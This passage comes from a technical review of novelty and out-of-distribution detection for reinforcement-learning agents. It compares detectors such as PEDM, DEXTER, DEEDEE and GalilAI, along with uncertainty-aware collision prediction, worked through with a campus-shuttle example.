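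Nasvytis and colleagues also replaced the one-step alarm with a cumulative sum, a method known as CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Aₜ is the score at step t and Ā is the average score in familiar episodes. If Ā is 0.40 and a fault raises every score to 0.45, no single score need look remarkable. But the sum grows by 0.05 a step and passes a threshold of 1 after 21 steps. In the simplest test, DEXTER with this rule raised an alarm after an average of 20 steps for one kind of correlation and 28 for the other. PEDM with the same rule reached the end of the episode without an alarm.

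The comparison is less clear on the disturbances that Haider and colleagues designed. For the severe disturbances on CartPole, PEDM reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 and raised an alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER reached only 0.55 to 0.71 and took at least 50 steps. On Reacher, AUROC and delay rank the two detectors differently. The delays in the table below come from the versions with a cumulative sum, and a delay of about 200 steps means that the alarm came at the end of the episode or not at all.

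| Severe change on Reacher | PEDM AUROC | PEDM delay | DEXTER AUROC | DEXTER delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions multiplied by a factor | 0.95 | 197 | 0.69 | 53 |
| Noise in the actions | 0.99 | 53 | 0.62 | 130 |
| Constant added to the actions | 0.98 | 192 | 0.66 | 66 |
| Changed body mass | 0.56 | 201 | 0.73 | 52 |
| External force | 0.98 | 201 | 0.69 | 55 |

PEDM ranks transitions better in every row except body mass, but it raises the alarm later in every row except noisy actions. The delay may come from the threshold, which is based on the highest sums in familiar episodes. A few large prediction errors in those episodes would push it up.

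DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten tests with minor disturbances, which Nasvytis and colleagues count in its favour. By Haider and colleagues' definition, this sensitivity is closer to a fault, because a detector should not raise an alarm while the policy performs as well as before. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that slight disturbances, such as a malfunctioning joint, can damage a robot over time. Whoever maintains the robot may well want that warning, but it may be unwelcome to someone who loses an hour of work to every alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both detectors together.

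### Two statistics instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 statistics with two and keep the rest of its design. (Christian Schroeder de Witt worked on both detectors.) One statistic is the mean of the last ten values of a reading. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²), with d = Σᵢ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)²

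where x₁₀ is the latest value and s and σ are settings. Aljaafari and colleagues set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on 100 additional episodes. If all ten values are equal, k is 1.5. If the latest differs from each of the others by 0.5 and σ is 1, then d is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and k falls to about 0.16.

Neither statistic measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise. The likely reason is that correlated errors do not cancel when averaged as independent errors do. Over ten steps, the mean of independent errors has a tenth of the variance of a single error. If each error is instead 0.95 times the last plus a small random change, the mean keeps about 85% of the variance. The mean of a window therefore strays much further than it did in training, even if no single reading does. Consistent with this explanation, a version of DEEDEE that uses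 only the mean has an AUROC of at least 0.80 in all six CartPole tests with noisy observations.

Across the 24 tests with correlated noise on CartPole and Reacher, the full detector beat DEXTER in 16 and tied once, and it beat PEDM in 23. The paper's text claims that it beat PEDM in all 24, but the results include one loss, 0.82 against 0.87, with strong observation noise on Reacher. PEDM also did far better on four of the five severe changes to Reacher's dynamics, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.72. Two statistics are evidently enough to detect persistent noise, but they work much less well than a prediction when an action suddenly has a different effect.

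The main claim for DEEDEE is that it needs roughly 600 times less computing. On 45 episodes of Pusher, training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE was therefore about 550 times faster than DEXTER but only about 110 times faster than PEDM. In a moving vehicle, though, training time matters less than the time needed to score each new step.

DEXTER and DEEDEE both average their scores over all the readings, which Aljaafari and colleagues warn may dilute a fault when there are many readings. If the score for one of forty readings rises by 0.4, the average rises by only 0.01.

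Another limit is that neither detector uses the actions. Both learn what the readings usually look like under a particular policy, which is not quite the same as learning how the environment responds. On the first day of term, crowds might make the shuttle stop and start more often than it did in training. DEXTER and DEEDEE could raise an alarm even if the brakes worked as usual, while PEDM, which takes the braking commands into account, should not. ACTI, the transition detector of Mittag and colleagues, also uses the actions and averages its scores over the last 20 steps.

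### A limit taken from the model itself

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object to thresholds that a designer has to tune. Tuning requires some idea of how large the anomalies will be, which a designer can't have for an unforeseen change. The objection is fair for RIQN, whose settings they had to adjust for each environment. It is weaker against PEDM and DEXTER, whose thresholds come from familiar data alone.

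Their method is for agents that already have a world model. They mainly use DreamerV2, which summarises the situation at each step as a probability distribution over internal codes. The policy acts on these codes, so an engineer could not simply bolt this detector onto a finished vehicle. The model can produce the distribution from different amounts of information:

| Distribution | What the model receives |
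|---|---|
| P | The history and the current image |
| H | The history only |
| X | The current image only |
| N | Neither |

The method compares them with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(P‖Q), which measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for P. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative. D(P‖H) is the model's surprise, meaning how far the current image shifts the codes from what the history alone predicted. The alarm stays silent as long as

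D(P‖H) ≤ D(P‖N) − D(P‖X)

The right side measures how much the image helps by itself. When the two divergences are written out, the terms that contain only P cancel, which leaves the average of log(X/N) under P. This is large when the image alone points to the same codes as the full information. Moving one term across gives a version that is easier to read:

D(P‖H) + D(P‖X) ≤ D(P‖N)

The loss from leaving out the image, plus the loss from leaving out the history, must not exceed the loss from leaving out both.

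Suppose there are only two codes, "clear" and "blocked", and each has probability 0.5 when there is no information. On an ordinary stretch of path, the history alone and the image alone each give "clear" a probability of 0.95, and together they give it 0.99. The surprise is then about 0.02 and the right side of the original condition is about 0.61, so there is no alarm. If a rider fails to give way, the history still gives "clear" 0.95, but the image alone gives "blocked" 0.95, and together they give "blocked" 0.99. The right side is still 0.61, but the surprise rises to 2.9 and the alarm sounds. The alarm also sounds whenever the image alone is a worse guide to the full result than no information, because the right side is then negative, while the surprise is a divergence and can't be negative.

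Nobody has to choose the bound, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular trained network. The theoretical argument assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. The support for real networks is empirical. Early in training, every new observation counted as novel, and later the average surprise in the familiar environment settled below the bound. Because the bound is fixed, an operator who wants fewer missed alarms has nothing to adjust, whereas Prashant and colleagues let the designer choose a confidence level.

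Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound in a small grid world called MiniGrid, in four Atari games and in simulated robot tasks with camera images. Its false alarm rate in unchanged environments was at most 1% in every test environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robot tasks. When the cars in Freeway became invisible, the alarm came almost immediately, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

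Other changes were much harder to detect. In a modified version of Boxing called OneArm, the alarm took an average of 53 steps and the AUROC was 0.71. When the damping changed on a four-legged robot, the AUROC was about 0.51. RIQN was sometimes much quicker. On CartPole, it detected a small perturbation after 6 steps instead of 52, but its false-alarm rate there was 68%, so its speed was partly due to chance. The experiments do not include PEDM or DEXTER, so they do not show how the bound compares with detectors newer than RIQN.

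Zollicoffer and colleagues also checked whether the policy's uncertainty rose with the world model's surprise. They measured the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over many actions. Entropy was only weakly related to surprise at every stage of training. This supports using a separate detector, at least when the alternative is the simplest kind of internal signal.

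The detector depends on the policy in another way, because the world model learns only from what the policy visits. In one MiniGrid task, the agent always walked from left to right through a door, so it had no reason to look at the door from the other side. When the agent started on the right in a later test, the detector flagged the back of the door instead of the change it should have flagged, a goal that no longer worked. Its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides.

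### When the policy never meets the change

The policy's usual behavior can also keep a detector from raising an alarm when it should. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021), in *GalilAI*, argue that an agent may miss a change in its environment because its policy never explores the part that changed. For example, if a shuttle brakes gently all summer, its stops give no evidence that its brakes have become too weak for an emergency stop. PEDM would predict each gentle stop correctly and make its first large error only when the shuttle had to brake hard, such as when a child ran into its path.

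A change that affects emergency manoeuvres matters even if the policy has not met it yet, because a good policy rarely uses these manoeuvres and they have to work the first time. A change is harmless if the policy will never meet it, for example in a corridor the robot will never enter.

Even when the agent meets a change, its ordinary behaviour may not reveal the cause. Sontakke and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent may mistake the effects for a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead yaw the aircraft from side to side and conclude from its poor response that something was wrong with the engine.

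GalilAI searches for experiments of this kind automatically. It assumes an agent that has trained in many environments that differ in known ways, such as the mass of a block, and that can summarise each environment as a list of numbers. Suppose that a robot fails to lift a block:

1. The agent summarises the new environment and finds the training environments with similar summaries. A block that will not move resembles a heavy block, so the agent selects the environments with heavy blocks.
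2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results split these environments and the new one into two groups. The best sequence puts the groups far apart while keeping the results within each group close together.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group by itself, the agent declares it out-of-distribution. A broken motor will make some movement turn out differently than it does with any heavy block. If the block is simply heavy, no movement will separate it clearly from the others.

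In 2021, Sontakke and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots, one with three fingers and three that walked or hopped, with ten runs for each combination of settings. On the three-fingered robot, it produced no false alarms and detected every change in the rate of sensor readings. Small changes were harder to detect, and for two of the moving robots, detection was poor when body mass was 0.8 or 1.2 times its usual value. Changes in gravity were the hardest, and the method detected them only when gravity was far from 9.8 m/s². The researchers compared the method with only one baseline, which they designed themselves. It used ensembles of networks to learn the dynamics of the old and new environments, then measured how much the two sets of predictions differed. This baseline had either low accuracy or many false alarms.

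The experiments that the robots discovered are impressive and somewhat alarming. One robot let itself fall to test gravity, one used its body as a sail and did front flips and rolls to detect wind, and one did headstands to test its own mass without depending on friction. These movements are harmless in a simulator, but on a campus path the equivalent of a front flip could injure someone, and the paper describes no limit on what the agent may try. The agent's objective rewards results that are far apart, which could favour violent manoeuvres over gentle ones.

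The risk is also greatest when the method is most useful. The agent experiments because its knowledge of the environment may be wrong, so it cannot rely on that knowledge to predict whether the experiment is safe. One experiment is not enough, because the search in step 2 has to try action sequences in both the new environment and the old ones. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand over control to a human once it has detected an unfamiliar environment, but by then it has already run the experiments.

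Doing no experiments is also risky, because the shuttle's weak brakes would stay hidden until someone needed them. A reasonable compromise is to let engineers choose the experiments in advance. The shuttle could make one hard stop at low speed on an empty path each morning, and PEDM could compare the result with its prediction. This would find the weak brakes safely. Unlike GalilAI, this approach would only test for faults that the engineers had already thought of.

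## The case for uncertainty inside a collision-predicting network

An external detector usually gives the whole situation one score, so it can't show which action would be safest. Some researchers therefore estimate uncertainty separately for each candidate action. Before every step, a neural network estimates the probability that each action will end in a collision, and the system measures how uncertain each estimate is. A planner then weighs both numbers against progress towards the goal.

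Suppose someone on an electric scooter approaches on the shuttle's left, and no scooters appeared in training. The collision estimates for steering left should vary widely, while those for steering right, where the path is empty, should agree. The shuttle can therefore keep moving and leave the scooter more room. Richter and Roy's detector would flag the whole image as unfamiliar and send the vehicle back to its safe prior behaviour. Lütjens and colleagues object that switching to a safety controller is often abrupt and can make the driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. Unpredictable driving is in itself dangerous among pedestrians, who have to guess what the vehicle will do next.

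A collision network can also prompt caution earlier than a transition detector such as PEDM, because it evaluates an action before the shuttle takes it. The detector can detect an unexpected state only after the shuttle has acted and that state has arrived. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), robots compared whole sequences of actions lasting 1.2 to 2 seconds. A sequence becomes gradually less attractive as uncertainty about it increases, so the vehicle can adjust its course or speed well before it needs an emergency manoeuvre.

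This approach works only if the estimates vary where training data was sparse. An ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers need a way to produce a spread of predictions.

### Bootstrapping and Monte Carlo dropout

Kahn and colleagues and Lütjens and colleagues combine two techniques. The first, bootstrapping, works as follows:

1. Collect n recorded examples. Each consists of what the robot observed, what it did next and whether it then collided.
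2. Draw n examples at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some examples will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Train a network on this resample, starting from its own random weights. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every member of the ensemble.
4. In use, give all the networks the same input. Their average is the prediction, and their variance is the uncertainty.

Any one resample has about a 37% chance of leaving out a given example. If the shuttle encountered a skateboarder just once, there is an 89% chance that some of five networks trained on that encounter and others did not, which can make their predictions about skateboarders differ. With twenty such encounters, practically every network would have trained on several. But if the data contained no skateboarders, no resample would contain any either. Any disagreement would then have to come from the networks'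 random starting weights and the different ways they extrapolate.

Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate network for each resample of the training data. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only five on their real robots, which had to decide in real time. They warn that so few resamples often give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

Dropout is cheaper. Engineers originally used it to stop networks from overfitting, and they turned it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving it on gives a measure of model uncertainty. The procedure, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network:

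1. At each training step, switch off a random selection of the network's units, so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.
2. After training, keep the random switching on.
3. Run the same input through the network many times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by arguing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to many possible functions.

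Dropout makes a network's output vary more when large contributions from different units cancel each other. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of four units, each of which is on 70% of the time. If each contributes 1, the output averages 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9. If they contribute 5, −3, 4 and −2, the average is still 2.8, but the standard deviation is 3.4 because the output depends more on which units are on. Training discourages this kind of cancellation on familiar inputs, since the prediction would go wrong whenever one unit of a cancelling pair was off. On unfamiliar inputs, cancellation isn't discouraged, but it may not occur. Kahn and colleagues note that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty, so they combine it with bootstrapping.

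Lütjens and colleagues run five bootstrapped networks twenty times each with dropout, which gives 100 predictions per action. Drawing the samples took an average of 32 milliseconds per step on a modest cloud computer, fast enough for a shuttle that makes ten decisions a second.

### Learning from gentle collisions

A robot that learns to predict collisions from its own experience needs to have some collisions first, and a fast one can destroy it. Kahn and colleagues wanted the early collisions to be slow ones. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and outputs a number f, which the logistic (or sigmoid) function turns into a probability:

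L(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives about 0.88. Bootstrapping and dropout produce many values of f for the same plan, with a mean E[f] and a variance Var[f]. The *risk-averse* collision estimate is

P̃ = L( E[f] + λ_STD √Var[f] )

The user sets λ_STD, which determines how much the uncertainty counts. At zero, the formula ignores it.

The standard deviation of f is added before the logistic function is applied because the function is almost flat when f is far from zero, so very different values of f can give similar probabilities. Suppose half the predictions give f = −8 and the other half −4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.018, and their standard deviation is only 0.009. With λ_STD at 2, adding two standard deviations to the mean probability would give 0.027. Kahn and colleagues' formula gives L(−6 + 2 × 2), or 0.12, more than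 four times as much.

The planner multiplies the risk-averse estimate by the square of the speed v and adds the cost of failing to do the task:

cost = C_task + P̃ λ_COLL v²

λ_COLL sets the weight of a collision. The energy of an impact also grows with the square of speed, so a collision at half the speed costs a quarter as much.

Suppose a shuttle has a target speed of 2 metres per second and incurs a penalty of 1 unit for each metre per second below it. Let λ_COLL be 1, λ_STD be 2 and the mean of f be −2, and assume for simplicity that f is the same at every speed. The average prediction is the same in all three rows below, and only the disagreement changes.

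| Standard deviation of f | Risk-averse estimate | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 2.0 m/s |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.6 m/s |

No alarm sounds at any point. The shuttle slows down because a fast collision has become too expensive to risk on a doubtful estimate.

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated drone that had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second, guided only by a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. They ran each experiment five times, with 20 rounds of 20 flights each time. Without the uncertainty term, the drone came close to its target speed but had high-speed collisions during training. Adding the term made the collisions slower. Large values of λ_STD also slowed the learning, and with the largest value the drone never reached its target.

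To check whether the uncertainty term helped only by making the drone slower everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced it with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone worse at its task and no safer. A constant of 100 made training much safer but substantially reduced performance. This makes sense because adding 100 before the logistic function pushes practically every estimate to 1, so the drone is penalized for speed whether or not anything is in its way. Raising λ_COLL did not make training safer. The comparison with constants is the most convincing part of the paper because it suggests that the variance contained real information about the drone's surroundings.

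The results on real robots are weaker. A Parrot Bebop 2 drone learned to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the system counted each takeover as a collision. Across five runs, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ_STD at 2 than at 0, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to learn and its final performance was suboptimal. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the planner may have been stuck in a poor solution because it had no incentive to explore, or that the uncertainty estimates were too pessimistic. Pessimistic estimates would keep a robot overly cautious in places it could already handle.

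They also tested a small radio-controlled car with a target speed of 1.2 metres per second and let it crash at full speed. With the uncertainty term, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as without it. Both versions ended up avoiding collisions in almost 70% of their drives. But there were only two runs of about 15 minutes for each setting, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

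In all these experiments, the environment was unfamiliar because the robot had only just started to learn. Kahn and colleagues expect the method to help with novelty more generally. They compare it with systems that learn to predict unsafe situations and then hand over to a safety controller. Such a system may classify a completely new and dangerous place as safe, whereas bootstrapped networks are more likely to disagree about it. Their robots also need no hand-designed safety controller, because they slow down when the estimates disagree. These arguments are reasonable, but none of the experiments tested them by changing the environment after training. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) later applied a similar idea to a small rally car, widening the range of actions it could take as its value estimates became more certain.

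### Putting a price on uncertainty

Lütjens and colleagues extended the method from fixed obstacles to pedestrians, who move and react to the vehicle. One observation reveals little about where a person is going, so they used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which process a sequence of inputs and retain information from earlier ones. Each network receives the recent observations and actions, together with one of 11 *motion primitives*, short manoeuvres that differ in heading. It outputs the probability P of a collision. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost, carries it out for one time step and then starts again:

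cost = λ_v Var(P) + λ_c E(P) + λ_g t_goal

Var(P) and E(P) are the variance and mean of the 100 predictions, and t_goal is the estimated time from the end of the manoeuvre to the goal. After training, the weights are 200, 25 and 2.

Suppose manoeuvre A takes the shuttle close to the person on the scooter and manoeuvre B takes it around her. A has a variance of 0.02, a mean collision probability of 0.05 and a time to goal of 4 seconds. For B, the figures are 0.002, 0.08 and 5 seconds.

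| Part of the cost | A: pass close | B: go around |
|---|---|---|
| Variance × 200 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Mean collision probability × 25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Time to goal × 2 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Total | 13.25 | 12.40 |
| Total without the variance | 9.25 | 12.00 |

B is slower and has the higher predicted risk, but the planner chooses it because the predictions for it agree. Without the variance term, it would choose A. The planner switches to B when A's variance passes about 0.016, and the shuttle changes from one heading to another. The shuttle can therefore become cautious only as gradually as the list of manoeuvres allows, although eleven options are considerably better than a single emergency mode.

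Unlike Kahn and colleagues, Lütjens and colleagues do not multiply the uncertainty by the vehicle's speed. They point out that slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway. Their vehicle instead avoids directions in which the predictions vary.

One drawback of summing the costs is that saving enough time can outweigh any danger. With these weights, a collision that is certain to happen adds 25 to the total, as much as taking 12.5 seconds longer to reach the goal. Lütjens and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must choose the weights so that the collision cost exceeds the goal cost.

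A penalty on uncertainty would also make training harder, because a vehicle that avoids everything uncertain never learns about it. Lütjens and colleagues therefore start the weight λ_v at −50,000 and raise it linearly to 200. A negative weight rewards uncertainty. At the start, A would cost about −991 and B −88, so the planner would choose A for its uncertainty, and the other two terms would hardly matter. The weight stays negative for more than 99% of the increase, so the vehicle seeks out uncertainty until almost the end and then begins to avoid it.

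They tested this schedule on a vehicle whose goal lay behind a fixed obstacle. When the obstacle was close to the start, a vehicle with a constant penalty got stuck in a policy that ended in a collision in 80% of runs. With the increasing weight, the vehicle found a better policy in an average of five training sessions. When the obstacle was farther away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

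Kahn and colleagues do the opposite, penalising uncertainty throughout training because their robots can break. Lütjens and colleagues can reward it because their collisions happen in a simulator. A team that wanted to keep training the campus shuttle on campus could not use the negative weights.

### Tests with disturbed observations

Lütjens and colleagues began with a simple network trained only on obstacles to the vehicle's right. When they placed an obstacle on the left, the network predicted both collisions and safe passage for headings that led into it. But its uncertainty was high for those headings, so the planner could steer away from the obstacle.

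For the main experiment, they trained the LSTM networks with a simulated pedestrian who followed a cooperative collision-avoidance model, then disturbed the observations in four ways. They added random noise to the pedestrian's position and velocity, dropped 20% of the observations, hid her velocity or hid her position. The uncertainty in the table is the sum of the variances for all 11 manoeuvres, averaged over 20 sessions of 50 episodes each. The last column compares the vehicle with one with λ_v set to zero.

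| Test condition | Summed variance | Collisions compared with λ_v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Hidden velocity | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Dropped observations | 1.93 | Similar |
| Hidden position | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty rose clearly in all four new conditions, since the standard deviations were at most 0.134. The highest value, 2.41, is close to the maximum of about 2.75, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 0.25 and the variances are summed over 11 manoeuvres. For a typical manoeuvre, many of the 100 predictions must therefore have been close to 0 and many others close to 1.

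Dropped observations caused the second-highest uncertainty, but the variance term did not reduce collisions in that case, although the vehicle with it reached its goal sooner than the one without it. Lütjens and colleagues do not explain this, but the uncertainty may have risen by a similar amount for every manoeuvre. The planner compares the costs of manoeuvres, so adding the same amount to each would leave its choice unchanged. The summed variance cannot show whether this happened. In one illustrated episode with added noise, the uncertainty was higher towards the pedestrian than towards open space. The vehicle with the variance term avoided her, while the one without it hit her after five time steps.

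The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second vehicle had λ_v set to zero throughout, so it lacked both the bonus for exploring during training and the penalty during the test, and either could have caused the difference. The two vehicles had similar collision rates in the training conditions, which suggests that the second had learned the ordinary task well enough. A fairer comparison would use one fully trained set of networks and turn off the variance term only for the test.

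### The pedestrian who did not seem unfamiliar

All four disturbances affected the vehicle's observations, whereas the paper's opening example is a person who does not give way. Lütjens and colleagues also tested this case by training the vehicle with cooperative pedestrians and then having it meet uncooperative ones, but the uncertainty did not increase significantly.

They offer two explanations. One is that these pedestrians were not new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while they are far away. The network has learned only from positions and velocities, and it may generalise well enough to cover uncooperative pedestrians, even though a person may think of them as a different kind of pedestrian. The other is that dropout is overconfident, as earlier researchers had observed.

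If the networks generalise correctly, their low uncertainty is justified and the vehicle will avoid the pedestrian anyway, but if dropout is overconfident, the vehicle may drive into her. Collision rates with uncooperative pedestrians would help to show which explanation is right, but Lütjens and colleagues report only the uncertainty.

Kahn and colleagues' argument about the logistic function suggests another possible cause. Lütjens and colleagues take the variance of the probabilities, after the function has flattened differences in f. If the predictions for passing close to the pedestrian were split between f = −8 and f = −4, the variance of the probabilities would be about 0.00008 and would add less than 0.02 to the cost. The networks' predictions about the manoeuvre's safety could therefore differ considerably with little effect on the planner. Measuring the variance of f instead would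 be a simple way to check.

A later experiment also found that changes in pedestrians' behaviour had a weak effect on uncertainty. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured uncertainty in the output of a robot's policy, which had been trained with one simulated person. They then added people or made the one person faster, up to eight times the usual speed. With Monte Carlo dropout, each additional person raised the epistemic uncertainty about the robot's heading by an average of 199% of its original value, while each additional multiple of the usual speed raised it by only 25%. With an ensemble, the increases were 82% per person and zero for speed. Yet a person moving at eight times the usual speed is surely unfamiliar to the policy, and is dangerous if the robot expects her to arrive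 later.

### Drones in mines and forests

Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) developed the design further in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, training a collision network entirely in simulation for a small drone called the Learning-based Micro Flyer. The network takes a depth image and the drone's estimated velocity, and it evaluates 64 manoeuvres. The system uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty about the network, and it varies the velocity estimate within its margin of error to see how much the predictions change. The cost of a manoeuvre is the mean collision cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation from both sources.

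Nguyen and colleagues also avoid trading safety for time. Their planner first discards every manoeuvre whose collision cost is more than a set amount above the lowest, then picks the remaining manoeuvre that points most directly towards the goal.

In a simulator with familiar obstacles and perfect velocity estimates, the drone had no collisions in 20 flights, with or without the uncertainty terms. Nguyen and colleagues then introduced new kinds of obstacles and made the estimated forward speed wrong by 1 metre per second, when the intended speed was 1.25 metres per second. The drone crashed in all 20 flights without the uncertainty terms, after about 26 seconds on average, but in only 10 with them, and the average flight then lasted about 63 seconds. This is a large improvement, but because the experiment changed two things at once, it does not show how much of the gain came from recognising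 unfamiliar obstacles and how much from allowing for a faulty speed reading. Crashing in half of all flights would also be unacceptable outside a simulator. The real drone flew through a corridor with new obstacles and 110 metres of an underground mine, but Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat these flights without the uncertainty terms for comparison.

*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that evaluates 256 manoeuvres and averages the collision predictions of three networks. Averaging makes the result more stable but discards the disagreement between networks, which earlier systems used as a warning. The networks occasionally proposed unsafe commands, especially in unfamiliar or very cluttered places, so Del Col and colleagues added a separate, non-learned supervisor. It divides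 the depth image into sectors, blocks any with obstacles too close, allows for the drone's size and rejects any manoeuvre towards a blocked sector.

In a dense forest in Helsinki, the new system completed all 15 of its 60-metre flights, compared with 5 of 15 for an earlier version and 8 of 15 for that version after additional training. Del Col and colleagues describe the supervisor as essential for safety, but they also improved the depth images, steering, position estimates and computing speed, and they did not test the supervisor separately. Their claim that the supervisor formally guarantees safety is too strong, because it can prevent collisions only with obstacles that appear in the depth image. In a forest with many thin branches that the camera often missed, the drone completed 12 of 15 flights.

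Kahn and colleagues presented the lack of a hand-designed safety mechanism as an advantage, but eight years later a system built on the same principle needed one. Estimating uncertainty for each action may still be useful alongside such a mechanism. A supervisor that checks distances can block a manoeuvre towards a tree, but it does nothing about a pedestrian who is three metres away and about to step into the vehicle's path. The planner has to predict that step, and it helps to know how uncertain the prediction is. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) uses an ensemble to predict where pedestrians will walk, and makes the ensemble's uncertainty a constraint on the planner instead of one term among several in its objective.

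All these systems need a planner that compares candidate actions, which limits where engineers can use them. *SCOPE* (2024), which presents a method for predicting which areas around a robot people will occupy, criticises the approach of Lütjens and colleagues because existing control policies cannot use it directly. If the campus shuttle's policy maps observations straight to steering commands, engineers would have to replace it with a collision network and a planner to use this approach, but they could add an autoencoder without changing the policy.

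Lütjens and colleagues considered measuring the uncertainty of such a policy directly but decided against it because the policy's output reflects several objectives at once, so high uncertainty might concern the quickest route rather than a collision. Flögel and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that a learned collision probability does not reflect how uncertain the policy is about its choice of action. Inspired by the collision network in Lütjens and colleagues' system, they also built one that took uncertainty estimates as inputs, but it worked well only when the disturbance was noise in the robot's own actions. They replaced it with a hand-set rule based on the policy's uncertainty and the distance to the nearest person.

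## The case for uncertainty inside value functions and policies

Many trained agents contain no network that predicts collisions, so engineers who want an internal signal have to get it from the networks the agent already has. The easiest to use is the policy. If it outputs a probability π(a) for each action, engineers can compute its entropy at no extra cost:

H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. The *logit margin* is a similar signal. It is the gap between the two highest logits, which are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

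Both signals measure how closely matched the actions are, which has little to do with how much training data there was. Suppose the campus shuttle has passed a bench in the middle of a path a million times, and going left is exactly as good as going right. The policy gives each side a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Then the shuttle meets the rider who does not give way. The network has no relevant training but still outputs logits, which may well be 8 for "left" and 0 for "right". The probability of "left" is then 0.9997 and the entropy is 0.003, so an alarm triggered by high entropy would miss the rider, even though it would go off at the familiar bench.

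García and Fernández made the same objection to Clouse's learner, which asked for help whenever its estimated values were close together. The usual level of entropy also depends on the training algorithm, since several popular algorithms reward the policy for keeping its entropy high. We should therefore expect the weak relation that Zollicoffer and colleagues found between entropy and their world model's surprise.

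### Disagreement among critics

Most reinforcement learning agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A network that estimates it is called a *critic* when it trains alongside a separate policy network, whose actions it evaluates. In Q-learning there is no separate policy network, and the agent simply takes the action with the highest Q. This section calls both kinds of network critics. A critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

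y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own estimate for the next step, and γ is a discount slightly below 1.

To obtain a novelty score, engineers train N critics and compute the variance of their estimates:

σ² = (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μ)²

where μ is the average estimate. With three critics, the shuttle might produce these figures:

| Situation | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Variance |
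|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student makes room | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Rider does not give way | 4 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 14 |

The two means are almost the same, so a single critic could easily rate the rider as no worse than the student. But the variances differ by a factor of about 500.

Critics can also give an early warning if each trains on its own target. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows that some popular methods lose uncertainty between one step and the next. Suppose that during training the shuttle reached the gate of a yard a few times but never drove on, and that three critics value the yard at 4, 10 and 13. With γ = 0.9 and no reward at the gate, their own targets for driving through it are 3.6, 9.0 and 11.7, so they disagree before the shuttle enters. If all three trained on the average target of 8.1,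 their disagreement about the yard would not carry over to their estimates at the gate.

Lütjens and colleagues object that policy uncertainty mixes several objectives, and the same objection applies to critics. A planner that treated uncertainty about a collision the same as uncertainty about the length of a detour would sometimes take a more dangerous path to avoid the harmless uncertainty.

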